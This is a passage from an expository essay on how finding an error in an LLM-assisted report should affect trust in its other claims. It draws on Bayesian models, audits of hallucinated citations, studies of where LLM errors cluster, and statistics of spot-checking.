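A typo should hardly lower trust, since careful people make them too. A leftover remark, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes, should lower it most, even though it contains no false claim about the report's subject, because almost anyone who read the passage would have deleted it. In the post that 404 Media quoted, Dietterich put such remarks in the same category as invented references.

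An invented reference does not necessarily mean that the rest of a paper went unchecked. Jessica's friend let an LLM reformat a reference list just before a deadline and did not check the result, but this is weak evidence about how carefully the friend ran the experiments. The two-state model assumes that an author checks either the whole document or none of it, but an author can check the results carefully without checking the bibliography.

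A cautious reader can allow for this by assuming a 50% chance that the author treated the rest of the report in the same way as the references, and that otherwise the invented source reveals nothing about the rest. The probability that nobody checked the rest is then halfway between 30% and 90%, or about 60%. The expected error rate is 9.4%, and trust in the whole document is 27%. Most of the disagreement about invented references seems to be about how closely the treatment of the references is linked to the treatment of the rest. Trust in the whole document should be near 7% for readers who think the link is very strong and stay at 47% for those who think there is none. The extent to which different kinds of error occur in the same documents is an empirical question.

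The reader should also check that the error is what it seems to be. The audit counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of four databases, and counted a real work with the wrong identifier as a reference error. CIDRAP put the automated system's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. Looking up a single flagged reference by hand is quick and worth doing before drawing any conclusion about the other claims.

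Sometimes an error is most useful as a reason to check more of the document. Retraction Watch's *University dean’s attempt to correct a paper turns into a retraction* describes a review article that cited papers which journals had later retracted. The authors proposed a correction and argued that the citations did not affect their conclusions. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, and the journal's editors investigated the other references and found enough problems with their relevance and accuracy to lose confidence in the content, so they retracted the article. An author told Retraction Watch that the journal never gave specifics about the remaining concerns. If so, readers can't tell how much worse the other references were, but the editors at least checked those references instead of judging them by the first few.

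### When an error teaches less

A reader who already knows that nobody checked the report learns nothing new about how it was made from finding the first error. The expected error rate in the rest stays at 15%, so the reader has no reason to trust the other claims less than before.

One discovered error should also lower trust less if the reader knows the generator's base rate of errors well. Suppose one reader has looked up 20 of an LLM's claims and found one false, while another has looked up 200 and found ten false. Both estimate the base rate at 5%. If the next claim each checks is false, the first reader's estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, but the second's rises only to 11 in 201, or 5.5%. People who have used a system for a long time are probably right to react less to its latest mistake.

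A discovered error hurts trusted authors more, at least in relative terms. With a 95% prior that the author checked, the expected error rate starts at 1.7%. Finding one random false claim raises it to 7.2%, more than four times as high, and whole-document trust falls from 64% to 37%. The author still ends up much more trusted than one who started at 70%.

A discovered error matters less for a claim that a separate source confirms. In the original example, each remaining claim has an 87% chance of being true after one is found to be false. Suppose the reader checks one of them against a separate source that would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If the source confirms the claim, the chance that it is true rises to about 98%. Without the discovered error, that chance would have been just over 99%, so the error lowers it by only about one percentage point.

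The source has to be independent in a fairly strict sense. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, each source responds only to the fact it is reporting on, not to other sources' reports. Two websites that copied the same press release fail this condition, and so do two answers from the same LLM, because it may repeat a mistake for the same reason it first made it.

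### When the reader cannot check the claim

So far the reader has known for certain that a claim is false, but more often a claim only seems unlikely. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) distinguishes *outcome-based* updating, in which someone learns whether a source was right, from *belief-based* updating, in which they judge the source by how well its reports fit what they already believe. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, a listener should become slightly more inclined to believe it and also think the stranger less reliable.

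Bovens and Hartmann's best-known model shows how both things can happen at once. It treats a reliable source as one that always reports the truth. An unreliable source is a *randomiser*, whose reports have no connection with the facts, as if it tossed a coin. Let *h* be the reader's prior probability that a claim is true and *r* the prior probability that its source is reliable. If a randomiser asserts the claim half the time, the probability of hearing the assertion is

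*hr* + 0.5(1 − *r*)

The first term covers reliable sources, which assert the claim only if it is true. Dividing that term by the total gives the new probability that the source is reliable. If an unlikely claim, with *h* = 0.1, comes from a source that the reader thinks is 70% likely to be reliable, the total is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. The source's probability of being reliable then falls to 0.07/0.22, or 32%. The probability that the claim is true rises from 10% to 39%, because the source may still be reliable.

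If the reader is certain that the claim is false, *h* is zero, and so is the new probability that the source is reliable. One error is then enough to discredit everything else from that source, which is close to Dietterich's sentence. This result follows from the assumption that reliable sources never make mistakes, which poorly describes people who write 200-claim reports. Even under this assumption, the reader goes back to whatever they would have believed about the other claims without the source, rather than concluding that those claims are false.

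Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model is less strict. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible reliabilities for each source, from always right to always wrong, and updates those probabilities as reports come in. A source at the bottom of the range is *anti-reliable*, meaning that its assertions are evidence for the opposite. An LLM that gets 15% of its claims wrong is far from anti-reliable, so a reader who takes each of its statements as evidence for the opposite has badly overreacted.

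Belief-based updating may not help much in practice. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that had to form beliefs without knowing how good their evidence was. In the main comparison, each agent received ten reports about one hypothesis from one source. Agents that adjusted their trust according to how well the reports fitted their current beliefs were about as accurate as agents that kept the same moderate trust throughout. Without outside knowledge, agents could not tell a consistently wrong source from a consistently right one. Hahn and colleagues also found conditions in which no strategy helped. For someone reading the 200-claim report, this is a good reason to verify a few claims rather than rely on how plausible the rest sounds, especially since LLMs are good at sounding plausible.

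### Gell-Mann amnesia

Some readers don't generalise from an error at all, which is the opposite mistake to Dietterich's harshest reading. The novelist Michael Crichton called this *Gell-Mann amnesia*, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Someone reads a newspaper article about their own field and sees that it is full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts the foreign news as much as before.

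In the two-state model, a reader with this habit still expects 5.2% of the remaining claims to be false, when the right figure is 13.1%. The difference may not matter to someone who wants only one fact from the report, but it matters a great deal to someone who relies on the conclusion. That reader thinks there is a 47% chance that all the essential claims behind the conclusion are true, when the real chance is 9%.

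Crichton thought the rest of the newspaper was almost certainly not worth reading, which goes too far. Different reporters write about physics and foreign affairs, and they mainly share an editor and house standards. The expert has also read the physics article more critically than most people read anything, so finding one mistake in it would mean fairly little. Finding that most of it is wrong would mean more, and Crichton had in mind articles that got the whole story backwards. There is more reason to distrust the rest of a report that one LLM wrote in one session, though the LLM may still be much worse at some kinds of claim than others.

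People sometimes do trust a source's later claims less after an implausible one. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 416 people online to rate how convincing they found various claims. In one scenario, a nurse tells someone that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, or, in the version other participants read, recommends plenty to drink. The nurse later says that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks and strokes. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the second claim 0.64 points lower on average after an implausible first claim than after a plausible one, even though nobody had asked them to think about reliability.

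The effect was small, and the comparison with a group that saw no first claim was inconclusive. The first claims were also only surprising, and no one told the participants that they were false. In one of the earlier experiments, surprising claims clearly lowered people's ratings of the speaker, but a repeat with different participants was inconclusive. So the study provides some evidence that people carry distrust from one claim to the next when the same person makes both within a few sentences. It provides less evidence about readers who turn the page of a newspaper or scroll through a long report.

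Collins and colleagues also found overreaction. When a speaker seemed unreliable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, participants treated the speaker as anti-reliable, believing the claim less than they had before hearing who made it. The researchers worry that this contributes to political polarisation, since people can come to distrust anyone who says something unexpected and then count that person's evidence against whatever it supports.

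### Whether anyone stands behind the text

The 70% prior in the two-state model usually comes from the author's reputation. TsviBT argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, that LLM text has no such reputation. People who assert something in public risk some of their reputation. Others track how often they are right, perhaps separately for mathematics and for personal advice, and can ask them follow-up questions or trace a rumour back to whoever started it. A sentence from an LLM, in TsviBT's words, is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". If a person publishes it under their own name, readers may apply that person's track record to something the person never really asserted.

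If TsviBT is right, much of the loss of trust should come before anyone finds an error. A reader who learns that an LLM wrote the report and that no person vouches for it should drop the 70% prior and assume that nobody checked. Trust in each claim then starts at 85%, trust in the whole document starts close to zero, and finding the first false claim changes neither.

Readers still have some evidence to go on. They can measure how often an LLM is wrong and decide how far to rely on it, as they can with a thermometer, even though neither has a reputation at stake. But they can't learn from the error rate whether anyone looked at a particular claim or why it is there.

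TsviBT allows that the objection weakens "quantitatively" as a person edits the text. Thinking about a sentence and leaving it alone can also count as editing, if the person would have changed it had they found something wrong. Endorsing a claim requires something similar, and an author can't meet that requirement just by finding the paragraph plausible.

One commenter thought the argument had little to do with LLMs because much the same would apply to someone who paid a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. People have rarely worried about this because ghostwriters cost far more than LLMs. In either case, the person who signs the text takes responsibility for words they may not have read closely.

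Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first contains an easily verified 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The second collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of how human rights abuses happened. The number would be just as valuable if an LLM had produced it, but the accounts would be worthless. TsviBT's argument is therefore strongest for claims that readers can't check and have to take on someone's word.

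The same commenter worried about a popular post by a LessWrong author named Buck, who had used Claude to write it and then heavily edited the output. The post included first-person statements about Buck's teenage years online. Buck published the draft from before Claude was involved, and it contained the statements the commenter had singled out, word for word. This showed that the statements were Buck's own, but the commenter still found it hard to say whether the finished post counted as LLM-generated.

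A harder case is an author who openly adopts claims without checking them. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), which lists Claude as co-author, admits that some of the arguments, examples and citations on Stafiniak's philosophy blog come from the model. Stafiniak keeps them because they make an interesting picture, and compares the work to curation. The essay also warns that an LLM can build a coherent case, with citations, that drifts towards what the user would like to be true. It defends the articles on the grounds that they are openly attributed to Claude, offer conjectures, and would not exist without the LLM.

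That is a reasonable defence of publishing the articles, but it gives readers no reason to treat the citations as checked. Choosing claims because they are interesting does not lower the error rate, and may raise it if surprising claims are more often false. Stafiniak comes close to a remedy in a postscript, proposing to separate the theses an author would defend under pressure from those the author is only trying out.

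The 200-claim report could use a similar distinction. Suppose the author checks the 40 essential claims to the 1% standard, says so, and labels the other 160 as unchecked LLM output with a 15% error rate. On average, 12.2% of the report's claims are false, nearly as many as in the report where the reader found an error. But whole-document trust is 67% instead of 9%. If a reader finds a false claim among the 160, trust should stay at 67%, as long as the author really checked the other 40.

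## Where errors fall in AI-assisted documents

*Clustering* is the tendency of errors to occur together, in the same document or in the same part of one. The stronger it is, the more a reader who finds one fabricated reference can infer about the claims nobody has checked. Clustering is easiest to measure in references, because software can look up millions of them.

### One or two in most affected papers

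The broadest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). The team searched for each title in two large databases, used an LLM to clean up entries it couldn't find, and searched Google Scholar for those still missing. Some real references fail such a search because of odd formatting or an obscure source, so the team took the failure rate from before LLMs were common as a baseline and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN.

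On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1 points. The second share should have risen much more if a few authors had been posting papers full of invented references. SSRN had more of these severe cases, with the two shares rising by 7.4 and 2.0 points respectively.

Topaz's audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of those papers had only one or two. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a similar pattern at six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of 17,842 papers, 295 contained a hallucinated citation, and about two thirds of the 295 had no more than two suspect references. The researchers stopped checking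 each paper once they had confirmed one fabrication, so the counts per paper may include suspect references they never checked.

Thinly spread does not mean randomly scattered, though. If Topaz's 4,046 fabrications had landed at random on 2.5 million papers, the average would be about 0.0016 per paper, and the expected number of papers with two or more would be roughly

2,500,000 × 0.0016² / 2 ≈ 3

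Probably none would have three, whereas CIDRAP reports that 246 papers had at least three. Some papers have much longer reference lists than others, and the rate rose steeply over the period, but these differences can't explain a gap that large.

Readers can use the same figures to estimate how likely the other references in a paper are to be fabricated once the paper is on Topaz's list. The audit verified 97.1 million references, about 39 per paper, and roughly one in 24,000 was fabricated. The affected papers had an average of 1.44 fabrications each. Excluding the first fabrication in each paper leaves an average of 0.44 among about 38 other references, or one in 86. That is about 280 times the normal rate, but almost 99% of these other references exist.

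Someone who checks a few references at random and finds a fabricated one should worry more about the paper, because such a check is more likely to find a fabrication in a paper that has many. The 246 papers with the most fabrications are 9% of those affected but contain between 18% and 37% of the fabrications, depending on how many of the other affected papers had two.

### Audits that found concentration

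A much smaller audit seems to contradict this picture. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, İlter (2026) checked the references in 50 surveys of research on LLMs and generative AI, all posted on arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. The paper's first version reported that 17% of citations led nowhere. After a reader asked about that number, İlter found that it came largely from software errors. When text extraction from a PDF lost the space after an identifier, the program read the following words as part of the identifier. It also treated fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 citations that the first version called phantoms turned out to be fabricated.

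For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful entries by hand. Thirteen of the 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. Eleven of the thirteen were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none.

Those two papers had other faults too. The whole audit found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier. Six of them were in one of these papers, though fewer than one would be expected from its share of the references. The other paper had the most partial matches, which are titles that only roughly resemble a known work. The partial-match count is partly circular as evidence of other faults, because the software had classed eight of the thirteen fabrications as partial matches.

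*Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a February 2027 conference, also reports some concentration of errors. It identifies 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers. One paper had seven, and five papers together had 20.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. İlter asked where the fabrications were, while Zhao and colleagues asked what a typical affected paper looked like. İlter's worst paper had seven fabrications, but because its bibliography had 336 references, they made up only about 2% of it, and the larger audit would have put the paper in its least contaminated group.

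The methods also differ in what they miss:

- Zhao and colleagues looked for titles that do not exist. Nine of İlter's thirteen fabrications were "chimeric", combining parts of real works with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two even had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. A title search can accept some of these as real.
- Topaz's team could verify only references with a DOI or a PubMed identifier, as Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out. That left out more than a fifth of the total. A commenter at Retraction Watch described a materials science paper with at least nine apparent inventions whose DOIs did not resolve, and argued that the excluded references were probably where the most blatant fakes were.

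Topaz's counts per paper are therefore likely to be too low. False alarms tend to occur one per paper, which makes fabrication look more thinly spread than it is. In Sakai and colleagues' audit, only 5% of papers with one suspect reference contained a confirmed fabrication, compared with 14% of those with two, 41% with three and 61% with four. All ten papers with nine or more suspect references contained at least one confirmed fabrication. An automatic flag is weak evidence on its own but strong evidence when the same paper has several.

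Readers who run reference-checking tools can expect many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five on 104 references that they had verified by hand. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references.

İlter's audit is the most careful of these about individual references, but only four of its papers had any fabrications, so one more bad paper could have changed the rate considerably. The reported margin of error, from 0.08% to 0.25%, is too narrow because it treats the references as independent. The larger audits are better evidence of how common each pattern is. Together, they suggest that most affected papers have one or two fabrications, while a small group accounts for a disproportionate share of the total.

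### Whether bad references predict bad results

None of these audits tested whether papers with fabricated references are more likely to have false results. Most of the dispute over arXiv's rule is about parts of the paper that the audits didn't check, since they covered only references.

A direct test would pair each paper that has a fabricated reference with a similar paper from the same field and month that has none. Reviewers who did not know which was which would then rerun the analyses, recalculate the statistics or check a sample of the factual claims. Zhao and colleagues built similar matched groups, but used them to compare authors rather than results.

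The closest the researchers came to testing for a link between invented references and other weaknesses was to compare accepted manuscripts with 30,981 that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically audit bibliographies, so the researchers took the higher rate as a sign that invented references occur alongside other weaknesses. That is plausible, but moderators may have rejected some manuscripts because they noticed the references. Moderators also judge whether a paper belongs on arXiv, and they can reject one that has no false results.

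Readers can't assume that moderators, journal editors or referees have removed nonexistent citations. An estimated 78.8% of them passed moderation. In the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained.

There is better evidence that an invented reference casts doubt on how the authors chose their other sources. In papers with hallucinated citations, even the real references were more often to prolific and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers were. The invented references showed the same pattern. This suggests that an LLM also recommended many of the real works, and it may have left out less famous work that disagreed. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

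Other findings weaken the link between a nonexistent reference and the author's own use of an LLM. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can pick up such a reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear in the reference lists of other papers. An author who copies one is careless, but this kind of carelessness was common long before LLMs.

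Hallucination rates were also lower in papers with more authors, and authors who cited nonexistent works had published much less before 2023 than their matched counterparts. Inexperience might lead to both invented references and weak results. If so, an invented reference would still be a useful warning sign, but it would tell less to a reader who already knows that the authors are new to research.

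So the size of the link is still a matter of judgement. For a report with an invented source, the two-state model put whole-document trust between 7% and 47%. The audits suggest that the top of that range is too high for a paper with many fabrications, but they provide much less evidence about a paper with one.

### Errors within a single text

Even in a report known to be written entirely by an LLM, errors may be more common in some parts than in others.

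Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise long documents. They split each summary into small factual statements and used another model to score how well the source supported each one, from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score typically fell towards the end. For the longest articles, it fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. In human-written summaries of news articles, the score dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline does not seem to be a feature of summaries in general.

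Mistral 7B mostly did not show this pattern, and all four models date from 2024. Llama showed it less when it summarised an article in chunks and then merged the results, with the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrinking from 10.3 points to 2.0. A report that an LLM wrote one section at a time may therefore have no weak ending, or may have one in every section.

One explanation for why longer answers are less accurate is *error propagation*, in which an LLM makes a mistake and then builds on it. Another is that the LLM starts with the facts it recalls most reliably and turns to less reliable ones when it has to keep writing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested both explanations on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). They asked it for biographies of 183 people and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and Google. They found support for 94.5%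 of the statements in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words.

To test whether early errors lead to later ones, the team changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than in the unaltered version. Having more text before a passage also made almost no difference to its accuracy.

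But running out of facts did seem to matter. GPT-4o was 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate, depending on the topics, when it wrote about 400 words on one part of a person's life than when it split the same length between two parts.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found instead that models made more errors later in a long answer. They gave 16 small models 600 long questions, each asking for five facts about one topic. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Errors also came in runs, which the researchers describe as cascading. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with 45% when the models had not just made a mistake.

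The runs of errors are real but are weak evidence that one error causes the next. Only the fourth and fifth answers can follow three errors, and accuracy was already low there. Half the topics also came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a model that knows nothing about a topic will get several answers wrong in a row even if no answer affects another. The experiment with altered first sentences avoids both problems, so the second explanation looks stronger for GPT-4o. Much smaller models might behave differently.

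The pattern of errors matters more than their cause to a reader deciding what to believe. Several errors close together suggest that the LLM is unreliable on the topic being discussed, so nearby claims about it deserve more suspicion than claims elsewhere.

The effect on the conclusion may still be small. In GPT-4o's biographies, the correlation between one statement being wrong and the next being wrong was only about 0.1, and it disappeared at greater distances. Suppose the 40 essential claims in the 200-claim report come one after another, with a 5% error rate and this correlation. After a true claim, the next is true 95.5% of the time instead of 95%, so whole-document trust is

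0.95 × 0.955^39 ≈ 0.16

With independent errors, the figure was 13%. Differences between documents matter far more, and raised it to 47% in the two-state model. The correlation of 0.1 does not capture these differences, because the researchers measured it within each biography, relative to that biography's own error rate.

Fiction shows a different pattern. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) prompted a range of LLMs for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used software to look for contradictions. Most kinds of contradiction appeared, on average, between a third and halfway through. Longer stories had roughly as many contradictions per page as shorter ones. This would fit the idea that LLMs run out of facts, since a story needs few outside facts. But a contradiction can occur only after the story has established something to contradict, and the software missed almost half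 the errors the researchers planted to test it. The study is therefore a poor guide to where errors fall in a factual report, but it is a good reason to check more than the last page.

### How often LLMs get claims wrong

The calculations so far have used hypothetical base rates of 5% and 15%. Real rates depend heavily on the kind of claim, the model and whether it can search the web.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference. Only 50.9% of the references had every field correct, including year, journal and page numbers. But the most common fault was a missing field, and the models invented only 1.8% of the fields outright.

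Even with search, LLMs cited unfamiliar papers less accurately. They got 92.7% of reference fields right for well-known papers, but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page numbers were the worst, with accuracy falling from 93% to 41%. A report on a recent topic is therefore likely to have more faulty references than one on an established topic, even if the same LLM wrote both.

Errors also clustered within individual references. When the author, year or publication type was wrong, the venue or DOI was also wrong in roughly three quarters to nine tenths of cases. Often the model had described a different paper. A wrong year is therefore a reason to look up the whole reference, but a missing issue number usually is not.

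The study doesn't allow a fair comparison of accuracy with and without search. GPT-5 got 85.1% of the fields right for the 49 papers where it skipped the search, but 48 of those papers were well known, which is presumably why it relied on memory.

Fabrication rates were much higher in older tests without search. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fabricated between 18% and 55% of the references in literature reviews. Those models had to come up with the references themselves, which is harder than filling in the details of a paper the user has named. The drop from 55% to 1.8% does not measure progress, because the tasks differ and the first figure counts whole references while the second counts fields.

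| Kind of claim | Models | Help available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a named paper | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 49.1% of references had some fault; 1.8% of fields invented |
| References for a literature review | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (historical) | None | 18–55% fabricated |
| Facts in a short biography | GPT-4o (historical) | None | 5.5–9.5% unsupported |
| Summary of a supplied document | Llama 3.1 8B (historical) | The document itself | 13–21% of sentences unfaithful |

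Only the first row is reasonably current, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The biography figures fall between the two hypothetical base rates. Yang and colleagues' summary figures are for a small model, and a leading 2026 model would probably do better. Even so, they show that an LLM can still misreport a source it has been given.

None of these studies measured how often a 2026 model misquotes a source or copies a figure wrongly. The error rates for references are a poor substitute, because a wrong figure can overturn an argument that a wrong page number would seldom affect. To estimate the error rate for the figures in a particular report, a reader will have to check some of them.

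## What a spot check shows about the part left unchecked

A *spot check* means verifying some claims to judge the rest, and the *remainder* is whatever is left unverified. Suppose a reader picks 30 claims at random from the 200-claim report and finds that all 30 are true. Suppose also that the reader would have noticed any false ones, though most checkers are less reliable than that. The remainder is 170 claims, some of which may still be false.

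### Thirty clean checks

If a share *p* of the claims in a very long document is false, the chance that *n* random claims are all true is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians find the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut, called the *rule of three*, gives an upper bound on *p* of 10% for 30 clean checks.

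Auditors reason the same way. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate a company skipping a required step, such as a manager's approval, 5% of the time. If 60 sampled cases contain no lapses, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%, which matches 3/60. Two lapses would be too many to support that conclusion, even though 2 in 60 is only 3.3%, because a company that skipped the step exactly 5% of the time would produce two or fewer lapses in about 42% of such samples.

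The report has only 200 claims, so an exact calculation is possible. If one claim is false, the chance that a sample of 30 misses it is 170/200. If two are false, the chance of missing both is 170/200 × 169/199, and each further false claim adds another factor. With 17 false claims the product is 5.6%, and with 18 it is 4.6%. By the 5% convention, a clean sample of 30 leaves up to 17 false claims possible, which is a tenth of the 170 unchecked claims.

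| False claims in the report | Chance that 30 random checks find none | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 190 |
| 2 | 72% | 155 |
| 5 | 44% | 90 |
| 10 | 19% | 51 |
| 20 | 3% | 27 |

If only one of the 200 claims is false, a reader has to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A clean spot check is therefore good evidence that a report isn't full of errors, but very poor evidence that it has none.

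The 5% convention means that a report with 18 or more false claims would rarely pass the check. This is easily misread to mean that a report which passes is 95% likely to have 17 or fewer. But if every report from a source has 20 false claims, the ones that pass also have 20.

### When a sample carries no information about the rest

Suppose the reader knows that an LLM gets exactly 5% of claims wrong and that each error is independent of the others. The reader should then expect 8.5 false claims among the 170 left unchecked, whether the sample of 30 contained no errors or six, because errors in the sample don't affect the chance of errors elsewhere.

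The statistician Alexander Mood proved this in 1943. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derived it again in answer to a magazine article that had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Write C(170, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 170. Whatever the sample contained, the chance of *k* false claims in the remainder is

C(170, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(170 − *k*)

This formula does not include the number of errors in the sample. Allison and Ude had therefore concluded in their article that a sample gives no information about the batch it came from. Barnett replied that the sample is itself part of the batch. A clean sample lowers the expected number of false claims in the whole report from 10 to 8.5, only because the reader now knows that 30 of the claims are true. It also reduces the variance of that number by 15%, the share of claims checked.

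Even this limited information disappears if somebody corrects the errors found in the sample, as any sensible author would. The only false claims left are then in the unchecked part. If the error rate is already known, the sample doesn't help estimate how many there are, so the check's only benefit is the corrections.

If the reader knows the total number of errors instead of the rate, finding one is good news about the unchecked claims. Suppose an auditor announces that exactly ten of the 200 claims are false but doesn't list them. Each false claim the reader finds leaves one fewer in the remainder.

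W. Edwards Deming, a writer on industrial quality, used Mood's theorem to argue against sampling deliveries of parts. He preferred to inspect everything or nothing, depending on the costs. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis written for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, reviews the dispute that followed. Several later authors also rejected sampling inspection and recommended controlling the production process instead. Puntel points out that process control relies on samples too, so Mood's theorem would count against it just as much. The better reply was that the error rate isn't really known, because well-run processes sometimes go wrong and reliable suppliers sometimes have problems.

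Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reached a similar view mathematically. In the classical model, a factory that produces defects at a constant, tolerable rate should accept every batch without inspection. Inspection is justified because a batch is occasionally made while something is broken. In Hald's experience, even normal batches usually varied more than a constant rate would allow, and fitted a pattern in which the rate changes from batch to batch.

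A spot check is therefore informative about the rest of the document only if the reader is unsure of the error rate. Statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*. A reader whose uncertainty is Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly in the position of someone who has already seen *a* false claims and *b* true ones, and expects an error rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After the check, the reader adds the number of new false claims to *a* and the number of new true ones to *b*.

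Two readers might both expect 10% of the report's claims to be false. The first has little experience and starts from Beta(1, 9), while the second has a record of 1,000 comparable claims and starts from Beta(100, 900). After 30 checks that find no errors, the first reader's expected error rate for the remaining claims is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the second's is 100/1,030, or 9.7%. If the sample included six essential claims, the average for a random sample of 30, the first reader's trust in the whole document rises from 18% to 53%, and the second's rises only from 1.6% to 3.3%.

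The second reader has better evidence if the 1,000 claims are comparable. If they came from an LLM's raw output, they are good evidence of what the LLM gets wrong, but not of whether this author corrected it. So a reader who knows a generator's error rate very precisely can still learn a lot from a spot check.

What a spot check shows also depends on what the reader wants to learn about. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguished *enumerative* studies, which count things in a fixed collection, from *analytic* studies, which guide changes to the process that made those things. Valuing a warehouse's stock is enumerative, while comparing varieties of wheat is analytic. Someone deciding whether to rely on the 200-claim report has an enumerative question, and checking all 200 claims would settle it. An editor deciding whether to commission next month's report from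 the same LLM has an analytic question, and for that the 200 claims are only a sample of the LLM's work.

### Rebuilding trust after an error

In the two-state model used earlier, finding that one randomly chosen claim was false raised the chance that nobody had checked the report to about 87%. A random claim is true 99% of the time in a checked report and 85% of the time in an unchecked one. Each sampled claim that turns out to be true therefore multiplies the odds that nobody checked the report by 0.85/0.99, or about 0.86. Thirty true claims in a row multiply those odds by about 0.01.

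The table shows how trust recovers if all the new checks are of background claims.

| Clean checks after the error | Chance that nobody checked | Expected error rate in the rest | Chance that all 40 essential claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 13.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 58% | 9.2% | 28% |
| 20 | 23% | 4.3% | 51% |
| 30 | 6% | 1.9% | 63% |
| 60 | Under 0.1% | 1.0% | 67% |

Thirty clean checks almost restore trust in individual claims. They restore much less trust in the conclusion, and doubling the number of checks barely helps. By then the reader is nearly certain that the author was careful, but a careful author still gets 1% of claims wrong, so the chance that 40 claims are all correct is only 0.99^40, or about 67%. Checking more background claims can't raise trust in the whole document above that.

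The same 30 checks raise trust more if the reader uses them all on essential claims. If the reader draws them from the whole report and six happen to be essential, whole-document trust is also about 67%. If all 30 are essential, only ten essential claims remain unchecked, and trust is 86%. Ten more checks would cover all 40, and the reader could then trust those claims without inferring anything about the author's habits.

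A second false claim multiplies the odds that nobody checked by 15, and it takes about 18 true claims to cancel that out. So if the 30 new checks find 29 true claims and one false one, the chance that nobody checked falls from 87% to 54%, even with the second error.

### Choosing which claims to check

All these calculations assume that the reader picks claims to check at random. In practice, people check what is easy, such as references whose links open or facts in their own field. LLMs describe well-known papers much more accurately than obscure or recent ones, so the claims that are easiest to check are also most likely to be right.

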